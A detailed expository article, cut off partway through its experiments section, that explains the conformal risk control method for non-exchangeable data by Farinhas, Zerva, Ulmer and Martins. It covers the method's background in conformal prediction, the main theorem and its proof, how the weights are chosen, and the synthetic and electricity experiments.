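# Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control, by Farinhas, Zerva, Ulmer and Martins (ICLR 2024)

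## Conformal prediction and the two results the paper combines

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, by António Farinhas, Chrysoula Zerva, Dennis Ulmer and André Martins, gives a method for setting how cautious a predictive model must be to keep its average loss on new data near a limit the user chooses. The method does not assume that new data resemble old data, but its guarantee weakens as the two differ more. The four posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 2 October 2023 and presented it as a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. Their method belongs to conformal prediction, a set of statistical techniques that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, and combines two later extensions of them.

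### Split conformal prediction

A predictive model usually returns one answer for each input, with no reliable indication of how wrong the answer may be. Conformal prediction replaces that answer with a prediction set, which may be an interval of numbers or a list of labels. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true answer. The user picks an error level α, say 0.1, and the method aims for coverage of at least 1 − α.

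The simplest variant is split conformal prediction, for which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give this recipe:

1. Divide the labelled data in two. Train a model f on one part and keep the other part, n examples, as the calibration set.
2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that grows as the answer y fits the input x less well. For a model that predicts a quantity, the usual score is the size of the error, |y − f(x)|. For a classifier it can be the negative of the probability that the model gives to label y.
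3. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true answer, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q̂.
5. For a new input x, return every answer y whose score is at most q̂. With the error score this is the interval f(x) ± q̂.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th smallest calibration score. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, explain why this threshold works by imagining the 99 calibration examples and the test example in one unordered bag. If the order of the data carries no information, the test example is equally likely to be any of the 100 in the bag. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9.

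That argument holds however good or bad the model is. A bad model makes large errors, so the intervals are wide, but the coverage still holds. The guarantee also holds with a small calibration set, though the output can be useless. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine examples, the required position is past the end of the list, so the interval has to contain every number.

The guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the test example. A user has only one calibration set, and the coverage it yields may be somewhat above or below the target. For independent data without tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the exact distribution of this coverage. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points. The guarantee also does not apply to each individual input. Intervals can miss too often in one subgroup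 and too rarely in another even when the overall rate is exactly right. Both extensions below share this limitation, as does the method of Farinhas and colleagues.

### When the order of the data matters

The bag argument works only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same whatever order the examples are in. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

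Electricity records are a plain case where the property fails. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, used Australian data from 1996 to 1999 and predicted how much electricity passed between New South Wales and Victoria from the price and demand in each state. The amount transferred was noisier in the middle of the period than at either end. Errors from the calm early months are a poor guide to the errors of the noisy months, so the intervals came out too narrow there. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values on average, and most of the shortfall fell in one long stretch. Barber and colleagues then shuffled the same records, which makes them exchangeable, and coverage rose to 89.9%. (They ran full conformal prediction, a variant that refits the model for each candidate answer instead of setting calibration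 data aside. Its guarantee has the same form.)

Their remedy is to let some examples count for more than others. The user gives each calibration example i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, high if the example probably comes from nearly the same distribution as the test example and low if it probably does not. Under drift over time, that favours recent examples; for data spread over a map, it favours nearby places. The user has to fix the weights beforehand, without reference to the content of the examples. Dividing by one plus their sum gives the normalised weights:

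w̃_i = w_i / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n)

The remaining share, 1/(1 + w_1 + … + w_n), belongs to the test example, whose score is still unknown and is therefore treated as infinite. The method then goes up the sorted list of scores, adding their normalised weights, and sets q̂ to the first score at which the total reaches 1 − α. If every w_i is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

For data with any joint distribution at all, Barber and colleagues prove that

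coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i · d_TV(Z, Z^i),

where the sum runs over the calibration examples. Z stands for the whole sequence of calibration examples followed by the test example, and Z^i is the same sequence after example i and the test example have traded places. The symbol d_TV denotes total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap; a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. The sum is the gap term, the price of non-exchangeable data. It is large when heavily weighted examples are ones whose swap with the test example would change the distribution a great deal. For exchangeable data no swap changes anything, the gap term is zero, and a user who has weighted the data needlessly still has the full guarantee.

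Giving less weight to calibration examples that differ from the test example can shrink the gap term. Suppose there are 150 independent calibration examples. The latest 100 come from the same distribution as the test example, and the oldest 50 come from one that has nothing in common with it. Only the old examples contribute to the gap term, each with a distance of at most 1. If all the examples have a weight of 1, the term can reach 50/151, or about 0.33, which reduces a 90% guarantee to 57%. If the old examples have a weight of 0.1 instead, the term is at most 5/106, or about 0.05, and a weight of zero removes it.

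The drawback of low weights is that fewer examples effectively determine q̂. If all the weights are zero, the gap term also vanishes, but the interval contains every number. On the electricity data, giving older examples lower weights raised coverage to 89.0% and widened the intervals by about 7% on average.

Users cannot calculate this bound, since the distances depend on unknown distributions. Barber and colleagues argue that qualitative knowledge, such as knowing that drift is gradual, is usually enough to choose sensible weights. They also concede that, without further assumptions, no method could guarantee coverage for a test example from an entirely new distribution.

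The bound on lost coverage can be small even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. Suppose the probability of "yes" in a long run of independent yes-or-no outcomes alternates between 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, where ε is small. With enough outcomes, the alternation is easy to detect, so the sequence is far from any exchangeable one. But swapping two outcomes barely changes the sequence's distribution, so even unweighted conformal prediction loses at most 4ε of coverage.

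### From missed answers to other losses

Coverage counts an answer as either caught or missed, which is too crude for many tasks. If a photograph shows a fork, a cake and a dining table, a list with two of the three labels is partly right, and requiring all three for 90% of photographs may make the lists very long. The second extension, conformal risk control (CRC), comes from *Conformal Risk Control* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022). It lets the user choose a loss suited to the task and keeps the risk, which is the expected loss on the next example, at or below α, the highest risk the user will accept.

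The method needs a family of prediction sets C_λ(x), indexed by a number λ, in which increasing λ can add elements but never removes them. In multilabel classification, where one input can have several correct labels, the model gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and C_λ(x) contains the labels that score at least 1 − λ. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.8, for example, lowers the minimum score from 0.7 to 0.2. The loss is the fraction of the true labels that the set leaves out, and its expected value is the false negative rate. Setting α = 0.1 therefore requires the sets to contain at least 90% of the true labels on average.

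Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the calibration set and B the largest value the loss can take, which is 1 in this example. CRC picks

λ̂ = inf{λ : (n/(n + 1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α},

that is, the smallest λ that satisfies the inequality. If the data are exchangeable, the risk at λ̂ is at most α.

The term B/(n + 1) accounts for the test loss, which is unknown. If it were known, one could average it with the n calibration losses and take the smallest λ at which this average is no more than α; call it λ′. By exchangeability, the test example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is also no more than α. Since the test loss cannot exceed B, replacing it with B cannot lower the average, so λ̂ is at least as large as λ′. Because the loss never rises with λ, the expected test loss at λ̂ is no higher than at λ′.

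That last step fails for a loss that can rise as the sets grow. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses of this kind for which the risk at λ̂ comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the user chose. The guarantee also requires two milder conditions, that the loss is right-continuous in λ and that it is at most α for every example at the largest λ. The false negative loss meets the second condition because a set with all the labels misses none.

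The correction is small in practice. In the ICLR version of their paper, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) rewrite the inequality as R̂(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n. For B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration average can be at most about 0.091 with 99 examples and about 0.0998 with 4,000. They calibrated on 4,000 images from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 kinds of object, and measured the false negative rate on 1,000 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the rate averaged 0.0996, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Many single splits therefore ended above 0.1, as expected of a guarantee that holds on average.

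Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. Let C_λ(x) contain every answer with a score of at most λ. Then R̂(λ) is the fraction of calibration scores above λ, and the rule requires the number of such scores plus one to be at most α(n + 1). With 99 examples and α = 0.1, at most nine scores may lie above λ̂, so λ̂ is the 90th smallest score, which is the same q̂ as before.

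### The restriction each result keeps

Barber and colleagues drop exchangeability, but their theorem concerns only coverage. CRC accepts many other losses, but its guarantee requires exchangeability, except in some extensions to shifted data. People who apply CRC still state this condition first. For example, *NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on building controllers from requirements in ordinary language, requires the calibration and test observations to be exchangeable before it gives the selection rule.

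Many tasks need a method without either restriction. For a system that tags news articles by topic, the natural loss is the false negative rate, and the mix of topics changes from month to month. Weighted conformal prediction could guarantee only that the system's sets contain every correct tag with some probability, while CRC could bound the share of missing tags only if the stream of articles did not drift. Farinhas and colleagues aim to fill this gap by using the fixed weights of weighted conformal prediction in CRC's selection rule.

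## The algorithm, its guarantee and the proof

Conformal risk control (CRC) averages the calibration losses, adds an allowance for the unknown test loss, and takes the smallest λ at which the total is at most α. Farinhas and colleagues keep this rule but replace the plain average with a weighted one.

### The weighted rule

As in weighted conformal prediction, the user fixes weights w_i between 0 and 1 beforehand. With L_i(λ) for the loss on example i and B for the largest possible loss, the method picks

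λ̂ = inf{λ : w̃_1·L_1(λ) + … + w̃_n·L_n(λ) + w̃_{n+1}·B ≤ α},

where w̃_1 to w̃_n are the normalised weights and w̃_{n+1} = 1/(1 + w_1 + … + w_n) is the share left for the test example. If every weight is 1, this is CRC's own rule. Because the losses never rise with λ, a computer can find λ̂ by bisection.

Suppose B = 1 and α = 0.5, there are four calibration examples, and λ can only be 1 or 2, where 2 is more cautious. The model has been getting worse, so the newest examples have the largest losses.

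| Example | Weight | Normalised weight | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 0.25 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.214 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 (newest) | 1 | 0.286 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Test | – | 0.286 | counted as 1 | counted as 1 |

CRC gives each of the five rows a share of 1/5. At λ = 1 the total is (0 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1)/5 = 0.48, which is below 0.5, so CRC picks λ = 1. With the weights in the table, the total is 0.643 at λ = 1, which is above 0.5, and 0.464 at λ = 2, so the weighted rule picks λ = 2.

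The weights raise the total at λ = 1 in two ways. The two old examples with no loss count for less, which lifts the calibration part from 0.28 to 0.357. The allowance for the test example also grows, from 0.2 to 0.286, because the four examples now count as only 2.5. This second increase would occur even if the model had not changed. The larger allowance also means that no λ can satisfy the rule for an α below 0.286, whatever the losses are.

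### Theorem 1

Let A be a lower bound on the loss, usually 0. The main theorem of Farinhas and colleagues says that, for data with any joint distribution,

risk at λ̂ ≤ α + (B − A) · Σ w̃_i · d_TV(Z, Z^i).

The sum is the gap term from Barber and colleagues' coverage bound, in which Z^i is the data sequence Z with example i and the test example swapped. The new factor B − A puts the gap term on the scale of the loss. If the loss is 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, this factor is 1 and the theorem reduces to the coverage bound. If the data are exchangeable, the gap term is zero and the risk is at most α, as in CRC.

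In the four-example case, suppose the swap distances are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 from oldest to newest. With equal weights the gap term is 1.5/5 = 0.3, so the theorem limits the risk to 0.8. With the weights in the table the gap term is 0.65/3.5, or about 0.19, and the limit is 0.69.

As printed, the theorem requires only that the loss never rises with λ and stays between A and B. It leaves out CRC's two milder conditions, right-continuity and a loss of at most α at the largest λ. Theorem 1 needs them too, as two small examples (not from either paper) show:

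- Let the prediction set contain every answer with a score strictly below λ, and suppose every true answer has a score of exactly 1. The loss is then 1 up to and including λ = 1, and 0 for any larger λ. The infimum is 1, so the method picks λ̂ = 1 and misses every time, although the data are exchangeable and the gap term is zero. Using "at most λ" in place of "below λ" repairs this.
- If the loss is 1 at every λ, no choice of λ can bring the risk down to 0.5.

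Angelopoulos and colleagues also set λ̂ to the largest λ when no λ satisfies the inequality, and the weighted rule needs the same convention. These omissions are easy to fix. Miscoverage and the false negative rate meet both conditions when the sets are defined with "at most" and the largest set contains every answer.

Theorem 1 gives only an upper bound on the risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that CRC's risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) when the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and the losses are non-negative and have no jump at any λ fixed in advance. With 99 examples, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the risk lies between 0.08 and 0.1. Barber and colleagues have a similar result for weighted coverage. If no two scores are equal, coverage is less than its target plus w̃_{n+1} plus the gap term. Farinhas and colleagues give no such limit on how overcautious their method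 can be.

### The proof

CRC's proof relies on the threshold λ′, which is computed with the test loss included, being the same for any order of the examples. With unequal weights, the order matters because two examples that swap positions get each other's weights. The proof therefore fails even for exchangeable data. Barber and colleagues solved this problem for coverage by imagining a random swap, and Farinhas and colleagues adapt that solution to other losses.

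The adaptation needs one new tool, Lemma 1. If a function f takes values between A and B, then its expectations under two distributions P and Q satisfy

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ (B − A) · d_TV(P, Q).

The fair coin and the coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. If f is 2 for heads and 0 for tails, its expected values are 1.0 and 1.2, and the difference of 0.2 is 2 × 0.1. To prove the lemma, Farinhas and colleagues use the fact that total variation distance is half the largest difference in expectation that any function with values between −1 and 1 can produce. Subtracting (A + B)/2 from f and dividing by (B − A)/2 gives such a function, so its expectations differ by at most 2·d_TV(P, Q). Multiplying by (B − A)/2 then gives the bound for f, (B − A)·d_TV(P, Q). Barber and colleagues needed only the case in which f is 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise.

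Let K be a random position from 1 to n + 1, drawn independently of the data, that equals i with probability w̃_i. Let Z^K be the sequence of examples after swapping the example in position K with the test example. If K = n + 1, the sequence is unchanged. This swap is used only in the proof. For any sequence z of n + 1 examples, let λ*(z), the weighted counterpart of λ′, be the smallest λ at which the weighted average of all n + 1 losses is at most α.

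**λ̂ is at least λ\*(Z^k), for every k.** After the swap, the test loss has weight w̃_k and the loss of example k has weight w̃_{n+1}. Subtracting this weighted average from the left side of the selection rule leaves

w̃_k · (B − L_{n+1}(λ)) + (w̃_{n+1} − w̃_k) · (B − L_k(λ)).

No loss exceeds B, and w̃_k is at most w̃_{n+1} because no weight exceeds 1, so neither term is negative. Any λ that satisfies the selection rule therefore also keeps the weighted average for Z^k at or below α, which means λ̂ is at least λ*(Z^k).

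A weight above 1 would break this step and the guarantee. For example, with a single calibration example of weight 3, the miscoverage loss and α = 0.25, the normalised weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The rule then accepts any λ that covers the calibration example, so λ̂ is that example's score. If the calibration and test scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the test score is higher half the time. The risk is therefore 0.5, twice the limit, even though the data are exchangeable.

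**A larger λ cannot increase the loss.** The test loss at λ̂ is therefore no higher than the test loss at λ*(Z^K). In Z^K the test example sits in position K. Write F_i(z) for the loss of the example in position i of z, at the threshold λ*(z). Averaging over the random K gives

risk at λ̂ ≤ Σ w̃_i · E[F_i(Z^i)],

where the sum now runs from 1 to n + 1.

**Lemma 1 bounds the effect of undoing the swap.** Each F_i takes values between A and B, so replacing Z^i with Z changes its expectation by at most (B − A)·d_TV(Z, Z^i). For i = n + 1 the two sequences are the same, so the expectation doesn't change. The weighted sum of these bounds is the gap term. The remaining term is the expected weighted average of all n + 1 losses at λ*(Z), and that average is at most α by the definition of λ*. Right-continuity ensures that the average is at most α at the infimum itself, not only at values just above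 it.

The proof yields a slightly stronger result than the theorem. It can use the distance between the lists of n + 1 losses before and after the swap instead of the distance between the full data sequences. The distance between the losses is never larger and can be much smaller. For instance, changes in features that the model ignores may alter the data greatly without affecting the losses. Barber and colleagues give an example for coverage in which each input depends on the previous one while the noise in the outcomes is independent. In this example, the swap distance for the raw data stays above a fixed positive number, but the distance for the prediction errors of a least squares model shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

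### CRC's own results on shifted data

Angelopoulos and colleagues had already given two results for data that change. Proposition 3 of their paper deals with covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer does not. It requires the likelihood ratio w(x), which says how many times more probable the input x is in the test data than in the calibration data. If 80% of the calibration photographs show daytime scenes and 20% show night scenes, while the test photographs are half and half, the ratio is 0.625 for day and 2.5 for night. For a test input x, the rule is

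λ̂(x) = inf{λ : (Σ w(X_i)·L_i(λ) + w(x)·B) / (Σ w(X_i) + w(x)) ≤ α}.

The risk is then at most α, with no gap term. This bound still holds when weights exceed 1, because the weights are the true ratios and the allowance for the test example has its own weight w(x).

Farinhas and colleagues remark that Proposition 3 came without an experiment, which is true only of the 2022 version. Angelopoulos and colleagues added one for ICLR, calibrating on 100 synthetic examples with α = 0.1 and testing on inputs that were more spread out. The risk exceeded the limit with ordinary CRC, but the weighted version kept the risk within it, even when they estimated the ratios from 1,000 unlabelled test inputs.

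When its assumptions hold, Proposition 3 gives a better guarantee than Theorem 1, but it does not cover a change in the relation between inputs and answers, or dependence between examples. Errors in the ratio can also weaken the guarantee. Barber and colleagues point out that the coverage version of this method has no guarantee if the data are exchangeable but the user has weighted them for a shift that never happened. Fixed weights keep the full guarantee in that case.

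Proposition 4 is closer to Theorem 1. It concerns ordinary, unweighted CRC under any change of distribution, and states that

risk at λ̂ ≤ α + B · Σ TV(Z_i, Z_{n+1}),

where TV(Z_i, Z_{n+1}) is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the test example, each taken alone. Farinhas and colleagues call this a particular case of their theorem, with A = 0 and all weights equal to 1.

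For independent data, Theorem 1 usually gives a far better bound than Proposition 4. Barber and colleagues show that if the examples are independent, the swap distance d_TV(Z, Z^i) is at most twice TV(Z_i, Z_{n+1}). With unit weights, Theorem 1 therefore adds at most (2B/(n + 1)) · Σ TV(Z_i, Z_{n+1}), which is smaller than the addition in Proposition 4 by a factor of (n + 1)/2. With B = 1 and 99 calibration examples, each at a distance of 0.01 from the test example, Theorem 1 adds at most about 0.02, while Proposition 4 adds 0.99, which makes its bound useless.

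The claim does not hold for dependent data, because Proposition 4 fails there. The proposition is stated for any "sequence of random variables", but its proof compares the data with a sequence of independent draws from the test distribution. The proof then bounds the distance between the two sequences by the sum of the distances between their corresponding members. That step can fail unless the original examples are independent too.

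The bound in Proposition 4 can fail badly, as an example that appears in neither paper shows. Let Z_1 be a uniformly random point on a circle of circumference 1, with positions running from 0 up to 1, and let Z_2 be the point a distance δ < 1/2 further round. Z_1 is the only calibration example and Z_2 is the test example. The prediction set contains all positions up to λ, the loss is miscoverage, and α = 1/2. CRC's rule is ½·L_1(λ) + ½ ≤ ½, so the set must cover Z_1, and λ̂ = Z_1. The set then misses Z_2 unless the step of δ passes the zero point, which happens with probability δ. The risk is therefore 1 − δ, or 99% for δ = 0.01. But each point taken alone is uniform on the circle, so every distance in Proposition 4 is zero and its bound is 1/2.

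The second point is δ ahead of the first before the swap and δ behind it afterwards. The two distributions don't overlap, so the swap distance is 1 and Theorem 1 bounds the risk by 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. This bound is correct but doesn't help a user. No smaller bound would hold for every such pair, because δ can be arbitrarily small. If δ is exactly 1/2, ahead and behind are the same, so the pair is exchangeable and the risk and the bound are both 1/2.

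The swap distance can also be far too pessimistic. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, consider series in which each observation depends on the few before it. Moving the last observation to an earlier place separates it from its neighbours, which can change the joint distribution a great deal even if the series is stable over time. Ordinary split conformal prediction still often works well on such series. In their simulation, the noise was a moving average reaching t steps back, and the loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to t/n. They explain this with "switch coefficients", which measure how much the distribution changes when two blocks of the series, separated by a gap, are swapped. Observations inside a block keep their neighbours, so short-term dependence inflates this measure much less. Their result is about coverage with equal weights and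 does not extend directly to the weighted rule or to other losses.

### The unknown gap term

The main objection to Theorem 1 is that its bound, like the coverage bound, depends on distances that a user can rarely calculate. Without them, someone who sets α = 0.1 and runs the method on drifting data cannot report that the risk is at most 0.13, or any other number. The theorem does show how the guarantee weakens as the data depart from exchangeability.

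The gap term also doesn't distinguish shifts that raise coverage from shifts that lower it. Barber and colleagues note that coverage may fall below the target if outcomes become noisier over time, or exceed it if they become less noisy. Without further assumptions, the user cannot know in advance which will happen.

Farinhas and colleagues accept that the term is typically unknown, but they note that it vanishes for exchangeable data with fixed weights and that one can bound or estimate it in some settings. For independent examples, twice the distance between the individual distributions is an upper bound. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is easier to estimate. They present such estimates as a source of good heuristics, not as guarantees.

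One can also get a numerical bound by assuming a particular kind of change in the distribution. Barber and colleagues assume independent examples and use weights that shrink by a factor ρ with each step into the past. If an example's distance from the test example grows by at most ε per step, the gap in coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 0.02 for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago and has been constant since, the gap is at most ρ^k. With the same ρ, that is 0.37 for k = 100 and 0.05 for k = 300. Multiplying these bounds by B − A gives the corresponding bounds for Theorem 1. But the user has to know ε or k, which may be no easier to find out than the gap term itself.

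Angelopoulos and colleagues list the need to know the form of the shift as one of the two main limitations of CRC. A user can run the weighted rule without that knowledge, but still needs it to work out how strong the guarantee is.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025), a later paper on coverage, cites Farinhas and colleagues for the inequality in Lemma 1 but calls estimating total variation distance "impractical" without access to the densities. Correia and Louizos instead use a distance between the distributions of calibration and test scores, which they can estimate from samples alone, to bound the loss of coverage averaged over all target levels. For classifiers, one version needs no test labels, because the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the possible labels. Correia and Louizos concede that these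 bounds may be loose without prior knowledge of the shift.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. This distance is often much smaller than total variation because it compares only the probabilities that a score falls below some value, rather than those of every event. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound on lost coverage tends to 2, although coverage cannot fall by more than 1.

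## How the weights are chosen, and the three experiments

Theorem 1 holds for any fixed weights between 0 and 1, so the user has to decide how much to reduce the weights of old or dissimilar examples. Low weights on dissimilar examples can shrink the gap term, but they also raise w̃_{n+1}, the allowance for the test example, and leave less data for setting λ̂. Barber and colleagues left open how best to balance these effects.

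### The maximum-entropy argument

Farinhas and colleagues propose the normalised weights that minimise

(B − A) · Σ w̃_i · d_i − β · H(w̃_1, …, w̃_{n+1}),

where d_i is short for the swap distance d_TV(Z, Z^i). H is the entropy, −Σ w̃_i log w̃_i, which is highest when all n + 1 shares are equal and zero when one example has the whole share. The constant β > 0 sets how much evenness counts against a small gap term. The shares must add up to 1, and no calibration example may have a larger share than the test example.

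At the minimum, moving a small amount of share from one example to another cannot lower the objective, so (B − A)·d_i + β·log w̃_i is the same for every example. It follows that w̃_i is proportional to exp(−(B − A)·d_i/β). The test example has a distance of zero, so it has the largest share, as the constraint requires. Dividing every share by the test example's share gives the weights, w_i = exp(−(B − A)·d_i/β).

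Farinhas and colleagues give the solution as exp(−β(B − A)·d_i). This cannot minimize their objective, because a larger β should make the weights more even. With B − A = 1, d_i = 0.5 and β = 10, the correct weight is 0.95, while the printed formula gives 0.007. The error matters little because β is a free constant, and replacing it with 1/β gives the correct formula.

An assumption about drift then leads to geometric weights. Suppose the examples are independent, and an example's distribution differs from the test example's by at most ε for each time step between them. The swap distance is then at most 2ε(n + 1 − i). Using this limit in place of the unknown distance gives

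w_i = ρ^(n+1−i), with ρ = exp(−2(B − A)ε/β).

Barber and colleagues had already suggested weights of this form for gradual drift, and the entropy argument is a further reason to use them. However, it does not determine ρ, which depends on both ε and β, because the theory does not fix β. For losses between 0 and 1, ρ = 0.99 corresponds to a β of about 0.2 if ε is 0.001 and about 0.02 if ε is 0.0001. Farinhas and colleagues use ρ = 0.99 in both of their time-series experiments, as Barber and colleagues did in their simulations.

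### The gap term at ρ = 0.99

Suppose the data are independent, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and every time step in a long history supplies a calibration example. With ρ = 0.99, the weights add up to 99, so the allowance for the test example stays at 1/100 even if the user collects more data. An example 69 steps back has a weight of about 0.5, and one 500 steps back has a weight below 0.01.

If total variation distance grows by at most 0.001 per step, the gap term is at most about 0.20. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, it is at most about 0.75, even after capping each swap distance at 1. For independent data, Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound on the swap distance, 2d − d² instead of 2d, which lowers the two figures to about 0.18 and 0.67. The improvement is large, but a user who sets α = 0.2 is still only guaranteed an expected loss of at most about 0.40.

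After an abrupt change, the limits given earlier are about 0.37 with 100 newer examples and 0.05 with 300. If 1,000 examples are weighted equally, the corresponding limits are 0.90 and 0.70.

A plain window that gives the latest 199 examples a weight of 1 and all older ones a weight of 0 does about as well by these measures, and Theorem 1 also allows it. For independent losses of equal variance, the average over this window has the same variance as the geometric average with ρ = 0.99. Under the same drift, its gap term is also at most 0.20, and its allowance for the test example is 0.005 instead of 0.01. After an abrupt change, the window's gap term is larger at first (0.50 against 0.37 after 100 new examples) but smaller later (zero against 0.05 after 300).

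Farinhas and colleagues get geometric weights because they use entropy to measure how even the weights are. If they instead penalised the sum of the squared normalised weights, which determines how noisy the weighted average is, the best weights under steady drift would fall linearly to zero. They do not make this comparison.

### Synthetic data with ten labels

All three experiments compare the paper's method with only one outside method, ordinary CRC. Farinhas and colleagues built on the code from the two papers whose methods they combine. Their synthetic experiment adapts a regression simulation by Barber and colleagues to multilabel classification.

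Each of 2,000 examples has ten inputs, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and up to ten labels. Label m applies if input m, plus a little noise, exceeds 0.5, so an example has about three labels on average. This rule behaves differently in each of three settings:

- In the i.i.d. setting (independent draws from one distribution), it never changes.
- In the changepoint setting, it changes at steps 500 and 1,500. Each time, every label comes to depend on the input one place before its previous one.
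- In the drift setting, it moves gradually from the initial rule to the final rule of the changepoint setting.

From step 200 onwards, Farinhas and colleagues refit ten logistic regressions, one per label, on the odd-numbered past examples. They calibrate on the even-numbered ones and test on the next example. The prediction sets and the false negative loss are the ones CRC uses for multilabel classification, and α is 0.2. These are the mean false negative rates over 10 trials:

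| Setting | CRC | Non-exchangeable CRC |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Changepoints | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

CRC exceeds the limit in both settings where the rule changes, while the weighted method stays below it. On i.i.d. data, both methods meet the limit, and the weighted method's lower false negative rate of 0.181 means that it was more cautious than necessary. The lower rate isn't an improvement, because any method can lower its rate by returning more labels.

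The allowance for the test example probably explains this extra caution. CRC's calibration set grows from 100 to about 1,000 examples during a run, so its allowance becomes very small, while the weighted method's allowance levels off. If i in ρ^(n+1−i) counts time steps, as the printed formula suggests, only every second step contributes a weight, so the weights add up to about 50 and the allowance is about 0.02. If i counts calibration examples, the allowance is about 0.01. These allowances make the accepted average calibration loss lower than CRC's by about 0.014 and 0.006, respectively, and the observed difference of 0.010 lies between the two.

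Barber and colleagues found the same effect in their i.i.d. simulation, where weighting raised coverage from 90.0% to 90.7% and widened the intervals from 3.31 to 3.39.

Extra caution probably also explains some of the benefit in the other two settings. But weighting lowered the rate by only 0.010 when nothing changed, compared with 0.050 with changepoints and 0.043 under drift, so most of the benefit in those two settings must come from favouring recent examples.

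The means cover a whole run, so the risk may have exceeded 0.2 at some steps even when the mean is 0.196. Just after a changepoint, the weighted method has not yet adjusted, because nearly all the weight is still on examples from before the change. Farinhas and colleagues also ran a version in which λ is the number of labels to return, in order of estimated probability, and saw the same pattern.

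### Electricity transfers

To test the method on real drift, Farinhas and colleagues used ELEC2, the set of Australian electricity records that Barber and colleagues had used. Like Barber and colleagues, they predicted the amount of electricity transferred between the two states. The data consist of 3,444 half-hourly records, all from between 9 a.m. and noon to remove most of the daily cycle.

The model is a least squares regression f, refitted at each step, and the prediction set is the interval f(x) ± λ. The λ-insensitive loss is zero if the true value lies in the interval and otherwise is the distance from that value to the nearer end. If the prediction is off by 0.12 and λ is 0.10, the loss is 0.02. Bounding the average loss does not limit how often the intervals miss. With α = 0.05, the level in this experiment, they could miss half of all values if they missed by 0.1 on average.

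Farinhas and colleagues scale the transfers to lie between 0 and 1 and set B = 1. Strictly, this bound also requires the predictions to lie between 0 and 1. Least squares does not ensure this, but clipping the predictions would.

The allowance for the test example takes up a large share of α because α is so low and the allowance must cover a next loss of up to 1, an error as large as the whole range of the data. An allowance of 0.02 uses 40% of α and limits the weighted average of the calibration losses to at most about 0.031. If the exponent counts calibration examples instead of time steps, the allowance is 0.01, or 20% of α, and the average can reach 0.040. CRC's allowance falls to about 1% of α by the end of the series.

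In the original order, CRC's λ̂ was too small for the noisy middle of the period, and its loss rose above the 0.05 limit. The weighted method's loss stayed near the limit throughout. Farinhas and colleagues report that on a shuffled copy of the records, all methods performed similarly and reached the desired loss. This result fits an allowance of 20% better than one of 40%.

They also combined the weighted method with weighted least squares, so that recent examples count for more in fitting the model as well as in calibration. This version reached the target with narrower intervals on average, as Barber and colleagues had found for coverage. On the original series, weighted regression reduced the average width from 0.606 to 0.527 at nearly the same coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction had wider intervals than this (0.565), even though it covered too few values. Much of the gain in efficiency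 therefore seems to come from a better model. Farinhas and colleagues did not test weighted regression with ordinary CRC, which would have shown how much the model alone protects against drift.

In both time-series experiments, the true answer becomes available after each prediction. This suits online methods, which adjust their threshold in response to recent errors. Farinhas and colleagues cite several such methods and note that the methods' assumptions and guarantees differ from those of Theorem 1, but they don't test any. The two experiments therefore show that weighting improves on a method that ignores drift, but not whether it is the best response to drift.

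### Question answering

The last experiment bases the weights on similarity of meaning instead of distance in time. It follows the set-up that Angelopoulos and colleagues used on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with reference answers. One model retrieves Wikipedia passages that may contain the answer, and another extracts several hundred candidate answers from the top 100 passages and scores them. The prediction set contains the candidates that score above a threshold.

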